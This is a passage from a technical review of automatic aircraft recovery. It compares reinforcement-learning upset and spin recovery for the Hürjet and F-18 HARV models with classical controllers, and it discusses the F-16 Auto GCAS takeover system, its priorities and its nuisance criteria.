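where $c_a$ and $c_e$ measure how abruptly the aileron and elevator commands change, as fractions of the largest possible change. The scale factors are 0.157 for roll and 4.5 for flight path, with no units given. They make sense if roll is in radians, where 0.157 is 9 degrees, and flight path is in degrees.

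Suppose the aircraft is climbing at 45 degrees and banked at 100 degrees, with the stick held steady. Then $r_\gamma=4.5/49.5\approx0.09$ and $r_\phi=9/109\approx0.08$, and the reward is about 0.09 out of 1. Levelling the wings while still climbing at 45 degrees would raise the reward to 0.32, whereas levelling the flight path but leaving the aircraft upside down would raise it to 0.76. The weights therefore favour correcting the flight path before the roll, even if the aircraft flies inverted for a while.

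Demir and colleagues chose these weights by rule of thumb rather than deriving them from the Hürjet's equations of motion. Cilan and colleagues, who used the same form of reward, set their scale factors for the angle and speed errors partly by experiment. They also found that networks could perform equally well with different weights if other training settings were tuned thoroughly. An inspector therefore cannot trace the 0.1 weight on abrupt commands back to a limit on how much the stick may move.

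### Requirements that turned up during training

The first version of the reward depended only on the two angles. The network learned to recover, but after a while its commands oscillated. The reward did not favor smooth commands, so Demir and colleagues added the penalties on abrupt changes. When these penalties were too heavy, the network stopped acting at all, because keeping the stick still avoided them.

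The next version multiplied the rewards for the two angles, so that one depended on the other, in the hope that the network would learn to correct the angles in order. In the 45-degree climb above, the reward for level wings would be about 0.02 instead of 0.25 until the flight path improved. Training never converged on an acceptable policy, even after a search for better settings.

Demir and colleagues then noticed that the recoveries often exposed the pilot to negative g. Load factor, measured in g, is the force a pilot feels from the seat as a multiple of body weight. It is 1 g in level flight and negative when the pilot hangs in the straps and blood rushes towards the head. The researchers write, without citing a source, that a load factor below -2 g can be lethal, and they changed the training so that an episode ended whenever it fell below that limit. They give conflicting descriptions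 of whether the roll reward still depended on the flight path in the final reward. In the results, they say that this dependence brought no improvement and that the best version combined the two angles, the penalties on abrupt commands and the g limit.

The new limit changed the manoeuvre. From a steep climb, the earlier network had corrected both angles at once and pushed the nose down. The new one turned the aircraft upside down, pulled the nose to the horizon and rolled upright. The equation for the flight path shows why this works:

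$$\dot\gamma=\frac{g}{V}\,(n\cos\phi-\cos\gamma)$$

Here $\dot\gamma$ is the rate at which the flight path turns upwards, $V$ is the speed, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $n$ is the load factor. In an upright 45-degree climb, pushing to -2 g makes the bracket $-2-0.71=-2.71$. Upside down, $\cos\phi$ is -1, so pulling to +2 g gives the same value. At 150 metres per second, either manoeuvre lowers the flight path by about ten degrees a second, but the push throws the pilot against the straps, while the pull presses the pilot into the seat. An engineer who has seen this equation can easily write "roll over and pull" into a conventional recovery law too.

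In the 1990s, Monaco, Ward and Barto had made much the same discoveries in *Automated Aircraft Recovery via Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained a controller to recover a simulated F-16 using only pitch. When they allowed larger stick forces, the controller could no longer reach level flight and oscillated around it indefinitely. They fixed this by giving it about 180 inputs instead of 30. Later they saw it exceed -1.5 g and 3.5 g, so they made those the limits and trained it further. It then recovered consistently from starts between 45 degrees below and 35 degrees above the normal pitch angle, compared with 45 degrees in both directions before. The nose-high range probably shrank because an aircraft that cannot roll has to push its nose down.

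In both projects, the engineers discovered that they needed a requirement when they saw the controller violate it. This is a reasonable way to do research, but it doesn't show them when the list of requirements is complete. The Hürjet reward has no term for lost height, airspeed, angle of attack or high positive g, which can make a pilot pass out. An aircraft at the top of an arc, with its wings level and almost no speed, also briefly meets the reward's goal just before it falls. Monaco and colleagues guarded against this by also requiring the rates of change to settle. The final Hürjet network may do well on all these points, but Demir and colleagues do not report checking them.

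### Why a training penalty does not enforce a limit

Ending an episode penalises the network only by removing the rewards that would have followed. Demir and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9, which means that each step's reward counts for 10% less than the one before. With at most 1 per step, all future reward is worth no more than $1/(1-0.9)=10$. The penalty for breaking the g limit is therefore finite, and training can favour a recovery that risks breaking it. For example, if a quick recovery earns 8 but has a 1% chance of breaking the limit at the outset and earning nothing, it averages 7.92, so training favours it over a slower one that earns 7.9 and never breaks the limit.

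In their next project, a learned system for avoiding the ground, the same engineers used a fixed penalty instead. Sevgili, Cilan and colleagues (2026), in *An Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Reinforcement Learning*, subtract 250, as much as a perfect run can earn, for exceeding -2 g, and the same amount for hitting the terrain. A moment at -2.1 g is therefore penalized as heavily as a crash, though any pilot would consider the crash worse.

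The load-factor penalty applies only during training. Afterwards, the network computes stick commands from its inputs and nothing checks the resulting load factor. A gust, a heavier fuel load or an error in the flight model could take the aircraft past -2 g, even though every training run stayed above it. Engineers can enforce a limit more directly with a separate function that corrects excessive commands before they reach the control surfaces. *Enhanced Flight Envelope Protection* describes one that acts on load factor, angle of attack and pitch rate, though it too is learned and would need its own evidence. Demir and colleagues regard the lack of external constraints as a strength because the network can find manoeuvres that a designer might miss, but it also makes the network harder to assure. Adding a limiter after training would not stop the network from rolling over and pulling.

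The discovered limits are still useful. Once someone has written down "never below -2 g", engineers can simulate a very large number of recoveries with any network and record the lowest load factor in each. Demir and colleagues have not published a distribution of these minimums.

### The comparison with the classical controller

Demir and colleagues say that experts judged the learned controller faster than the classical one after comparing them over the whole range of states. Their paper plots two cases.

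| Start | Angle to correct | Classical controller | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll -100°, flight path 45° | Roll | about 8 s | about 6 s |
| | Flight path | did not fully reach zero | about 8 s |
| Roll -30°, flight path 60° | Roll | about 12 s | about 8 s |
| | Flight path | did not fully reach zero | about 10 s |

In the first case, the classical controller exposed the pilot to negative g and the learned one did not. For the second, the paper says only that the "-g situation still exists", which may mean that the controllers differed in the same way or that the learned controller exposed the pilot to negative g.

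A flight path angle that never quite reaches zero may be deliberate. Youssef, Gousman and Combs (1995), in *Fuzzy logic approach to automatic recovery system*, outlined a pilot-activated system whose target was wings level, nominal speed and a slight climb, which is a sensible state in which to leave a disoriented pilot. If the Hürjet's classical controller has a similar target, the comparison penalises it for meeting that target. Demir and colleagues do not describe the controller's design or say how much effort went into tuning it.

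Both plotted recoveries also start in a climb, which is less urgent than a dive toward the ground, and neither is identified as a stall or a spin. The paper does not report the number of test runs, the success rate or the height lost, so the results cannot show whether $L\setminus C$, the set of states that only the learned controller can recover from, contains anything. They do suggest that the network recovers faster from some steep climbs.

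The experts' judgement deserves some weight, because people who know the aircraft can tell whether a manoeuvre is acceptable to a pilot and can spot requirements that nobody wrote down. For example, control engineers and other experts commented on negative g, according to the paper. But the experts were employees of the company, and there is no record of how many took part, how they scored the recoveries or whether they knew which controller was flying.

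Their judgement cannot establish a low failure rate either. If $N$ independent trials produce no failure, the true rate is below about $3/N$ with 95% confidence. An expert would need 12.5 hours to watch 3,000 recoveries of 15 seconds each, and seeing no failures would show only that the rate is below about one in 1,000. A program can run far more trials unattended, but the result would still apply only to the simulated Hürjet, and the real one may behave differently beyond the stall.

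### The claims to be first

Demir and colleagues describe their system as the first recovery algorithm "fully independent from traditional control algorithms" and the first adaptation of soft actor-critic to avionics. The second claim is wrong, because *Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault Tolerant Flight Control* (2022) had already applied the method to flight control. That paper also cites a 2020 paper on using soft actor-critic for the low-level control of drones. The Hürjet work may be older than its publication date, but its web references were last accessed in May and June 2024, well after both papers appeared.

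The other claim depends on what "fully independent" means. Monaco and colleagues, whom the Hürjet paper does not cite, kept a conventional inner loop between the learned controller and the control surfaces, so their system would not qualify. The paper does cite Lang and colleagues, who in 2022 used reinforcement learning to return a NASA model of an airliner to safe states in about 100,000 tests. Its summary of that work mentions no conventional controller. *Safely Learn to Fly Aircraft from Human* (2023) covered stall recovery by a network that learned first from human pilots and then by trial and error. The Hürjet team could more defensibly claim to have trained a recovery on the manufacturer's own model of a jet trainer and compared it with a classical controller for the same task.

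### The pilot as the switch

Because the pilot triggers the takeover, the system avoids the false alarms that the learned monitor in ADAM-DMS produced, and it never takes control from someone who is flying a steep turn on purpose. A pilot who presses the button unnecessarily at least knows that the aircraft is about to move by itself. The engineers also do not need to build a monitor that can distinguish aerobatics from an upset, which would be particularly difficult in a trainer.

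The learned recovery will not take over in time if the pilot does not realise that he needs help, cannot press the button or presses it too late. The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16’s Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016) names disorientation and loss of consciousness under high g as two of the most common human factors behind deaths and lost aircraft in combat aviation. A button can help a disoriented pilot only if he recognises his disorientation, and a pilot who has passed out cannot press it. An automatic system saved the unconscious pilot in the article. Other people cannot always step in, because they may not notice that the pilot needs help. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* quotes someone from a training mission who learned only afterwards, from the cockpit display recording, that a student had lost consciousness. The Hürjet's second seat may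 help, since an instructor on board could press the button for the student.

A conscious pilot can miss an upset too. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes a pilot who was concentrating on a display while the aircraft banked to 135 degrees and its nose dropped. An automatic system pulled the jet out about 2,600 feet above the ground. The jet was travelling at about 600 miles an hour, or 880 feet per second. Assuming for illustration that its nose was 30 degrees down, it was losing 440 feet every second, and pressing a recovery button six seconds later would have been too late.

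In *The Effect of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) had twenty airline pilots recover from a stall in a simulator, once when they expected it and once when they did not. All had practised beforehand in predictable scenarios. When surprised, they had significantly more difficulty following the recommended steps. Pressing a single button is much simpler for a startled pilot than following a sequence of steps, but the pilot must still remember to do it, and the experiment did not include a button. A report for EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, warns that startled pilots may drop well-learned procedures and do the first thing that comes to mind. Training would have to make pressing the button the first thing pilots think of, without leading them to press it whenever they are uneasy.

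The pilot's reliability also limits how much a better network can achieve. Suppose pilots press the button in time in 60% of the upsets that need it, and the network then succeeds in 95% of those cases. The system saves the aircraft in 57% of the upsets. Raising the network's success rate to 99% would increase that to about 59%, while getting pilots to press in time in 70% of upsets would increase it to about 67%. These figures are invented, and no one has published real ones for the Hürjet. Demir and colleagues tested the recovery from the moment the network took over, so their results don't show how often pilots would press the button in time.

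## Learned recovery from a spin in a fighter model

The Hürjet network cannot move the rudder, and neither of its published recoveries is identified as a spin. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Design for Aircraft Recovery from Loss-of-Control Scenario*, Sayyed, Konar and Sinha (2026) of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras trained a neural network to stop a spin in a computer model of an F-18 fighter. They compared the network with a conventional nonlinear controller.

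### How a spin sustains itself

Below the stall, an aircraft resists rolling because a dropping wing meets the air at a larger angle, gains lift and comes back up. Beyond the stall, a larger angle reduces lift and increases drag, so the dropping wing keeps dropping and pulls the nose towards it. The aircraft can then settle into a steady spin.

The nose points well below the horizon in an ordinary spin but stays close to it in a flat spin. According to Pilot Institute's *What Is a Flat Spin?*, very little air flows over the control surfaces in a flat spin, which makes recovery difficult and sometimes impossible. The spin Sayyed and colleagues simulated is nearly flat. The aircraft falls almost vertically at 208 feet per second, with an angle of attack of 71 degrees, and turns once every four seconds. The force on a control surface grows with the square of airspeed, so even in undisturbed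 air a surface would produce only about an eighth of the force it produces at 600 feet per second.

The rotation also couples the three axes. The equation for pitch shows how:

$$\dot q=\frac{I_z-I_x}{I_y}\,pr+\frac{M}{I_y}$$

$p$, $q$ and $r$ are the roll, pitch and yaw rates, $I_x$, $I_y$ and $I_z$ are the moments of inertia about the same axes, and $M$ is the aerodynamic pitching moment, including the elevator's contribution. Most of a fighter's mass lies along its fuselage, so the fraction in front of $pr$ is close to one. In the simulated spin, the aircraft rolls at 35 degrees per second and yaws at 84 degrees per second in the same direction. These two motions alone accelerate the nose upwards at roughly 50 degrees per second squared, and a weakened elevator has to counteract this acceleration.

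A control law tuned for normal flight is designed on the assumption that the axes are nearly separate and the surfaces have their usual effect. If one wing is low, the law lowers the aileron on that wing to lift it. In a spin, this increases the drag on the low wing and can pull the nose further round. If the nose is low, the law raises the elevator, which keeps the wings stalled. In the standard manual recovery, which Sayyed and colleagues summarise, the pilot instead sets the power to idle, centres the ailerons, applies rudder against the rotation and moves the elevator control forward. On some aircraft, however, it helps to deflect the ailerons in the direction of the spin.

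### Training on the HARV model

HARV, the High Alpha Research Vehicle, was a modified F-18 that NASA flew to study flight at high angles of attack. The Madras group's model of it moves in all six degrees of freedom, three of position and three of rotation. The network receives eight measurements: airspeed, angle of attack, sideslip (the angle at which the air arrives from one side), bank, flight-path angle and the three rates of rotation. It also receives target values for angle of attack (about 17 degrees), sideslip (zero) and bank (zero). It sets the elevator, ailerons and rudder every hundredth of a second, while the throttle stays fixed.

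The training method was proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The program flies a batch of episodes with the current policy and estimates whether each action was better or worse than expected. It then makes the better actions more likely, but stops rewarding a change once an action's probability has moved by more than a set fraction. This keeps one lucky or unlucky batch from changing the policy too much.

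The reward has two phases, an order that the researchers took from earlier work on flat spins. While the aircraft rotates faster than 0.17 radians per second, about 10 degrees, the reward for each step is

$$r_1=-(p^2+q^2+r^2)-0.3\,(|pq|+|qr|+|pr|)$$

The second bracket penalises the products that carry rotation from one axis to another. $r_1$ is about -2.9 at the start of the spin and close to zero at the threshold. Below the threshold, the reward depends mainly on the error in angle of attack. It includes a bonus of 5 for bringing that angle within one degree of its target, and bonuses of 3 each for sideslip and bank. A further term rewards each step that brings the aircraft closer to the target and penalises each step away from it, which speeds up learning without changing which policy is best. The reward has no term for height.

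Training ran for 6,000 episodes of up to 200 seconds each, at most about two weeks of simulated flight. The researchers chose a discount factor of 0.99 to encourage long-term rewards. With steps of a hundredth of a second, however, a reward one second ahead counts for 37% of its value and a reward ten seconds ahead for about 0.004%. Training therefore did almost nothing to favor actions that make a few seconds worse but speed up the recovery overall. Sayyed and colleagues attribute the network's speed to anticipation, but any such anticipation would extend only a second or two ahead.

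In the test, the aircraft spins for 30 seconds before the network takes over. The switch happens at a fixed time, so the study has no monitor. The network stopped the rotation and brought the angles to their targets, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet from a starting height of about 8,500. The paper does not state how long the recovery took. Its abstract says that the policy generalises to unseen upsets, but the paper specifies only one starting state and does not give the number of other starts or of successful recoveries.

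"Recovery" also has a narrow meaning here, since an aircraft with its wings level and its rotation stopped may still be in a steep dive. The controller has no target for airspeed or flight path, and the group acknowledges in a follow-up paper that the physics determines where both settle. Conventional control would have to complete the recovery, and neither paper tests handing control back to it.

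### The conventional controller recovers too

The rival was a sliding mode controller. For each angle, such a controller combines the error $e$ and its rate of change into a single number, which in its simplest form is

$$s=\dot e+\lambda e$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive constant. Whenever $s$ is zero, the error is shrinking at a rate proportional to its size. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 per second, an error of 10 degrees closes at 5 degrees per second and an error of 2 degrees at 1. The controller uses the equations of motion to work out the deflections that would cancel the aircraft's own dynamics. It then adds a push towards $s=0$, strong enough to overcome the largest modelling error that the designer expects. The push reverses whenever $s$ changes sign, so the surfaces may chatter, or flick rapidly back and forth. A pilot who holds full opposite rudder until the yaw stops and then centres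 it is doing something similar by hand.

The first paper describes the network's performance as satisfactory compared with this controller but gives no figures. In the follow-up, *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (Sayyed and Sinha, 2026), the sliding mode controller also recovered the aircraft, but the angle of attack reached its target 8 to 10 seconds later than with the network.

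So on this model, recovery from the spin does not require learning, and the case for a learned takeover depends on the seconds it saves. An aircraft that kept falling at 207 feet per second would lose another 1,700 to 2,100 feet in that time. If the network needed 4,000 feet to recover and the sliding mode controller needed 6,000, the learned controller would be indispensable only between those heights. Above 6,000 feet, either could save the aircraft, and the better understood one would be the natural choice. Below 4,000 feet, neither could. The real size of this range is unknown because neither paper states how much height the sliding mode controller lost.

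A better conventional controller might narrow the band. Sayyed and Sinha chose the gains, the constants that set how hard the controller pushes, by experiment, and they do not say how much effort went into making the controller fast. It may also have been at a disadvantage in this spin, because its equations break down when an aircraft flies straight down and bank measured around the direction of flight has no meaning. They place that condition outside the normal flight envelope, but the spin in the first paper starts within four degrees of straight down.

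The network had a limit on how far it could move the surfaces but not on how fast, and its commands chattered, so real actuators might not keep up. The missing rate limit probably explains little of the network's lead, though, because a hybrid with rate limits recovered almost as quickly and with much less chatter. The hybrid adds the sliding mode command to the network's whenever one of the three angles is more than about 3 degrees from its target. All these results come from one training run, and another might have produced a faster or slower policy.

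Sayyed and Sinha also tested the hybrid from 1,000 random starting states. It consistently reached the target, and the final error in angle of attack was mostly within half a degree. This is far better evidence than a single plotted recovery, but the range of starting states did not include the spin.

| Quantity | Spin in the first paper | Range of the 1,000 starts |
|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack | 71° | -10° to 60° |
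| Yaw rate | -84° per second | -30° to 30° per second |
| Roll rate | -35° per second | -120° to 120° per second |
| Pitch rate | 10° per second | -60° to 60° per second |
| Airspeed | 208 feet per second | 100 to 1,500 feet per second |

The paper gives the same ranges for the starting conditions of training episodes. If the spin-recovery policy trained within those ranges, it had not trained from a start like this spin, and the recovery is evidence in the network's favour. However, this is only one recovery, and the 1,000 trials did not test the network or the sliding mode controller alone.

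The hybrid's stability proof requires the corrective push to exceed the worst combined effect of the network's errors and outside disturbances. The hybrid switches that push off near the target, so the condition cannot hold there. The proof also ignores the limits on how far the control surfaces can move, although a controller is most likely to reach those limits in a spin. At best, the proof supports the claim that the sliding mode part will bring the aircraft back after it strays, provided the surfaces can still produce enough force.

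Other engineers have designed spin recoveries without learning. Raghavendra, Sahai and colleagues (2005), in *Aircraft spin recovery, with and without thrust vectoring, using nonlinear dynamic inversion*, worked backwards through the equations of motion from the desired movement to the control inputs that produce it. Rohith et al. (2020), in *Open loop interconnect control schedule design for spin recovery*, calculated a fixed schedule of control movements for an F-18 HARV model. *Aircraft flat-spin recovery using sliding-mode based attitude and altitude control* examines how much height such a recovery needs, a figure missing from the Madras comparison.

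Switching to a special recovery controller does not require learning either. In *Controller design using bifurcation map for aircraft spin recovery*, a sliding mode controller switches on once the aircraft has entered a spin and returns it to level flight. *Flight Control Design Based on Nonlinear Dynamic Inversion for Post-Stall Maneuvers* (2024) claims that a single dynamic inversion controller can cover the entire flight envelope, which would make the switch unnecessary. That controller also directs the engine's thrust, which many aircraft cannot do.

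### Earlier learned recoveries

The two-phase approach goes back at least to Donghae Kim's 2016 master's thesis at Seoul National University, *Optimal Spin Recovery for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Based on Reinforcement Learning*. Kim argued that typical autopilots lack the control power to recover an unmanned aircraft from a stable flat spin. He first found such a spin using bifurcation analysis, which traces how an aircraft's steady motions change as the controls move. One learned controller then reduced the rotation, and a second returned the aircraft to level flight.

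Kim compared the learned manoeuvres with a four-step procedure that imitates skilled pilots, which is a fairer comparison than an ordinary autopilot. He also checked them against trajectory optimisation, in which a computer searches for the best sequence of control movements from a given start. This shows how much slower a learned recovery is than the fastest one the model allows. Sayyed and colleagues could have used the same check to find out how much of their 8 to 10 seconds a conventional design could make up.

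*Reinforcement Learning-Based Optimal Flat Spin Recovery for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2017) is the journal version. According to Demir and colleagues, its method combined Q-learning with a conventional PID controller and recovered faster than other methods. Q-learning estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state, and the learned controller takes the action with the highest estimate. A PID controller responds to the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. Learning thus supplied only part of the recovery, whereas the HARV network sets every control surface itself.

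Later work moved to airliners. In 2022, Lang and colleagues used PPO to train a controller on NASA's Generic Transport Model, a small-scale twin-engine jet for research on upsets. Demir and colleagues do not say how many of the roughly 100,000 simulated tests failed. If none did and the tests were independent, the failure rate in that simulation would be below about 3 in 100,000. The same survey describes a 2021 study by Tomar and colleagues in which stall recoveries took between 70 and 300 seconds on average, depending on altitude. Recoveries took less time for the HARV and the Hürjet, but they ended under different conditions.

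### Simulated air beyond the stall

All these policies learned from equations that are least reliable beyond the stall, where the policies have to work. The air there breaks away from the wing in unsteady eddies that a few coefficients cannot describe. Airliners with the tailplane on top of the fin are known for stalls that are hard to recover from, and Pusztai writes in *Upset Dynamics and Deep Stall of the NASA Generic T-Tail Transport Aircraft* that their behaviour at high angles of attack is "still not fully understood".

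The HARV model has aerodynamic data for angles of attack from -15 to 90 degrees, so the simulated spin stays within its tables, but its equations leave out some effects of real flight. Sayyed and Sinha list hysteresis, the dependence of forces on past motion, among the problems of flight at high angles of attack, but the coefficients in their model depend only on the present state. The model is also symmetrical, so every sideways force or turning moment in it comes from sideslip, rotation or a control deflection. On a real fighter at a high angle of attack, the vortices from a long nose can form unevenly and swing the nose to one side even without any of these. The reward relies on the same symmetry, because the researchers expected sideslip and bank to return to zero largely by themselves.

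One remedy is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator during training. Each episode uses slightly different values for uncertain quantities, so the policy cannot depend on any one of them being exact. Sayyed and Sinha varied mass, aerodynamic coefficients and wind, but do not give the ranges. Their 1,000 test runs differed only in their initial state, so the results do not show how large an aerodynamic error the policy can tolerate.

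Randomisation works best for effects that the equations include but with the wrong strength. If rudder effectiveness might be 20% too high, training can cover that range. An effect that the equations omit effectively has a coefficient of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by a random factor. A designer can add random extra moments, such as a sudden sideways push on the nose, but only ones the designer has thought of. A policy trained on wide ranges must cope with very different aircraft, so it may recover more slowly in the real one, and speed was the network's only advantage in the HARV comparison.

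Wind-tunnel measurements reduce the uncertainty. Engineers can hold a small model at a fixed angle and measure the forces, rock it back and forth to measure how the forces change with motion, or turn it steadily on a rotating arm to imitate a spin. These methods capture steady rotation better than the irregular motion of entering and leaving a spin, which a recovery controller has to handle.

A free-flying scale model can spin and recover at little risk. To reproduce the motion of the full-sized aircraft, engineers must scale its mass and moments of inertia as well as its shape. In air of the same density, a one-ninth-scale model should fly at one third of the full-size speed and rotate three times as fast. This scaling cannot also match the Reynolds number, which is the ratio of the air's inertia to its stickiness and influences where the flow separates from the wing. The Reynolds number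 depends on speed multiplied by length, so on the model it is $3\times9=27$ times smaller than on the full-sized aircraft. The model's wing may therefore stall at a different angle.

Flight records also exist for the full-scale F-18, because earlier test programmes flew it at high angles of attack and in spins, and the HARV carried extra instruments to measure its aerodynamics. Engineers could replay the recorded control movements in the simulator and check whether the simulated aircraft follows the same path. Agreement would validate the model for the control movements that test pilots made. But a learned policy that flicks the rudder many times a second would take the simulated aircraft through motions that no pilot has flown, and the records would provide little evidence of whether the real airflow would respond in the same way.

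## Automatic ground collision avoidance, a takeover system already in service

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which pulls an F-16 up when it is about to hit the ground, has flown on US Air Force jets since 2014. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) states that Auto GCAS uses neither machine learning nor a neural network. Its developers still had to persuade pilots and the Air Force to let software overrule the person flying. None of the learned recoveries described so far has entered service on a crewed aircraft, and the developers of one would have to persuade them too.

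Auto GCAS follows the usual arrangement, in which a trusted backup takes over from an untrusted controller, but with a human pilot in place of the learned controller. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) uses ground collision avoidance as a worked example and classes the pilot as the "unassured function", because even a licensed pilot may become disoriented or pass out. The recovery manoeuvre is the trusted part, so the system's success is not evidence that an untrusted controller can serve as the last resort. It does show how a takeover function must behave when the pilot flies well almost all the time and rarely needs it.

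### From prediction to hand-back

While the pilot flies, the computer repeats a short routine in the background:

1. From the aircraft's present position, speed and attitude, it predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now.
2. It compares this path with a digital map of the terrain, after adding a safety buffer.
3. If the path clears the buffered terrain, the pilot keeps control and the routine starts again.
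4. If the path meets the buffered terrain, the computer takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.
5. As soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain, the computer returns control to the pilot.

The first three steps test whether the aircraft is still inside the region from which the roll-and-pull manoeuvre can recover it. Engineers don't have to map that region in advance, because the computer only has to check whether the present state is inside it. Hobbs and colleagues caution that such predictions become more sensitive to errors as the predicted path gets longer. This is a modest problem here because the manoeuvre takes only a few seconds.

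In May 2016, Auto GCAS saved a student F-16 pilot who had lost consciousness over Arizona in a turn at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues report that his jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Warnings sounded, and his instructor, in another aircraft, shouted over the radio at him to recover. Auto GCAS recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025), a pilot who blacks out under high g is incapacitated for 12 seconds on average and needs another 15 to recover. Falling at more than 900 feet per second, this jet would have hit the ground before those 27 seconds were over.

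The US Navy has developed a similar system, called ATAWS, for the older F/A-18s that the Marine Corps still flies. The system first gives visual and audible warnings, and takes over only if the pilot does not respond (Briggs, 2026, *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet*). These aircraft have manual throttles, so the system has to recover them without changing the thrust.

### Preventing collisions comes third

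The designers of Auto GCAS ranked its requirements by priority. The examples below come from a simplified list by Hobbs and colleagues.

| Priority | Examples of requirements |
|---|---|
| 1. Do no harm | The recovery must not hurt the pilot, damage the aircraft or leave it uncontrollable. The pilot can interrupt it. It must not start during aerial refuelling or after a failure in a subsystem it depends on. |
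| 2. Do not interfere | The recovery must not start during a landing. The pilot can turn the system off or choose a lower level of protection, and receives a notice when a recovery starts and ends. |
| 3. Prevent collisions | The recovery starts when the predicted path meets the buffered terrain, and ends as soon as the aircraft will clear it. |

Preventing collisions ranks last among Auto GCAS's requirements, and this ranking determines which one takes priority when they conflict. If a subsystem that Auto GCAS needs has failed, the system does not take over, even when the aircraft is heading for a hillside. The designers accepted that it would not prevent some crashes that it might have, in order to reduce the risk of it causing one on the far more numerous flights where the pilot needs no help. For example, if the navigation unit reported the horizon upside down, the computer could roll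 the aircraft onto its back and pull it into the ground. Hardware and software checks guard against such failures, for instance by looking for components that have stopped sending signals and for readings outside a reasonable range.

The off switch is a similar concession. A pilot who turns the system off has no protection, but Hobbs and colleagues report that pilots trusted it more because they could turn it off. In a psychological study during its development, one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch it off. A false takeover can therefore do harm beyond the immediate danger and disruption, because the pilot may fly without the system from then on.

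The first priority also includes the rule against starting a recovery at an excessive angle of attack or too low a speed. A learned spin recovery would have to act in the states where this rule keeps Auto GCAS inactive. The learned controller could stop the spin, and the fixed manoeuvre could then pull the aircraft out of the dive. But Auto GCAS's permission to act would not extend to the learned controller, because the designers of Auto GCAS chose not to have it act in those states.

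### What counts as a nuisance

Fighter pilots dive at the ground on purpose, so a rule such as "take over below 1,000 feet" would make the aircraft useless for low flying. The designers of Auto GCAS called a recovery nuisance-free if it began only after an alert pilot would already have pulled up. To turn this into a number, they measured how long the recovery could still wait:

$$\tau=\max\{s\ge 0 : h_s(t)\ge g_s(t)\ \text{for all } t\ge 0\}$$

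Here the aircraft holds its present course for $s$ seconds and then begins the recovery. Its height $t$ seconds into the recovery is $h_s(t)$, and the height of the ground beneath it is $g_s(t)$. The engineers called $\tau$ the time available. When $\tau$ reaches zero, a recovery started immediately will just scrape the ground.

In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles, bank angles and load factors, and started a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. After each run they rated the timing, their anxiety and how aggressive the manoeuvre felt. From these results the engineers set the criterion that a recovery is nuisance-free if it begins with less than 1.5 seconds available.

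The criterion requires the system to start between 1.5 seconds and zero, and the safety buffer has to fit into the same interval. For an aircraft descending at 500 feet per second, that leaves only 750 feet to cover errors in the terrain map, the navigation and the predicted path. More accurate prediction lets engineers shrink the buffer without making a crash more likely. If the buffer is still too large for very low flying, the pilot can select a mode that reduces it but gives less protection.

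The criterion also depends on knowing when a pilot would act, which is easy to measure for a dive but hard for a spin. Alert pilots can fly toward the ground and show when they would pull up. The equivalent for a spin would be when a competent pilot gives up on the normal controls, and none of the learned recoveries in the previous sections included that measurement.

The Navy made nuisance testing a separate phase of its ATAWS programme. According to Briggs, one squadron flew 16 flights over flat desert and mountains to check that the system would not give false warnings or start unneeded recoveries. The wider campaign included high-g manoeuvres and shallow strafing runs, in which the pilot dives to fire at a ground target. The engineers observed only minor anomalies and did not change the design. Sixteen flights are too few by themselves to establish a low rate of false recoveries. Even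 if none produced one, the true rate on such flights could be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence. The flights are still useful because test crews chose them to provoke false recoveries, and because the real aircraft behaved as the simulator had predicted. Engineers can therefore use the simulator to check many more flights.

### Aircraft and pilots saved

The latest official count, from the Air Force Safety Center in April 2022, credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) reported the count that month, and the outlet was still citing it in November 2025. Hobbs and Li put the number of pilots saved in the F-16s at 13. The F-22 has one seat, so the total is 16 pilots in 15 aircraft.

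Calling a recovery a save means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. That judgement is hard to dispute when the pilot was unconscious in a steep dive, but less certain when the pilot was disoriented and might have noticed in time. Counts of saves also exclude unneeded recoveries, so they do not show how often the system takes over wrongly in service.

Flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). The Air Force Research Laboratory claims in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that the system can prevent 98% of those deaths. If both figures are right, it could prevent nearly three quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths. Few safety functions could prevent so large a share, and a spin recovery function would have to justify its own risks with a smaller benefit.

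The system reached the F-35 in 2019. The Marine Corps is due to receive ATAWS in 2026. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will begin installing Auto GCAS on its newer F/A-18s and the EA-18G, their electronic warfare version.

### What made assurance possible, and what a learned manoeuvre would keep

Auto GCAS on the F-16 has one recovery manoeuvre, which is to roll level and pull up. A related system for avoiding other aircraft chooses among nine, and experimental versions for small drones and cargo aircraft have three or more. With so few manoeuvres, engineers can verify each in advance. Pilots also know what to expect, since they are trained to recover the same way, and Hobbs and colleagues report that this familiarity strongly improved pilots' opinion of the system.

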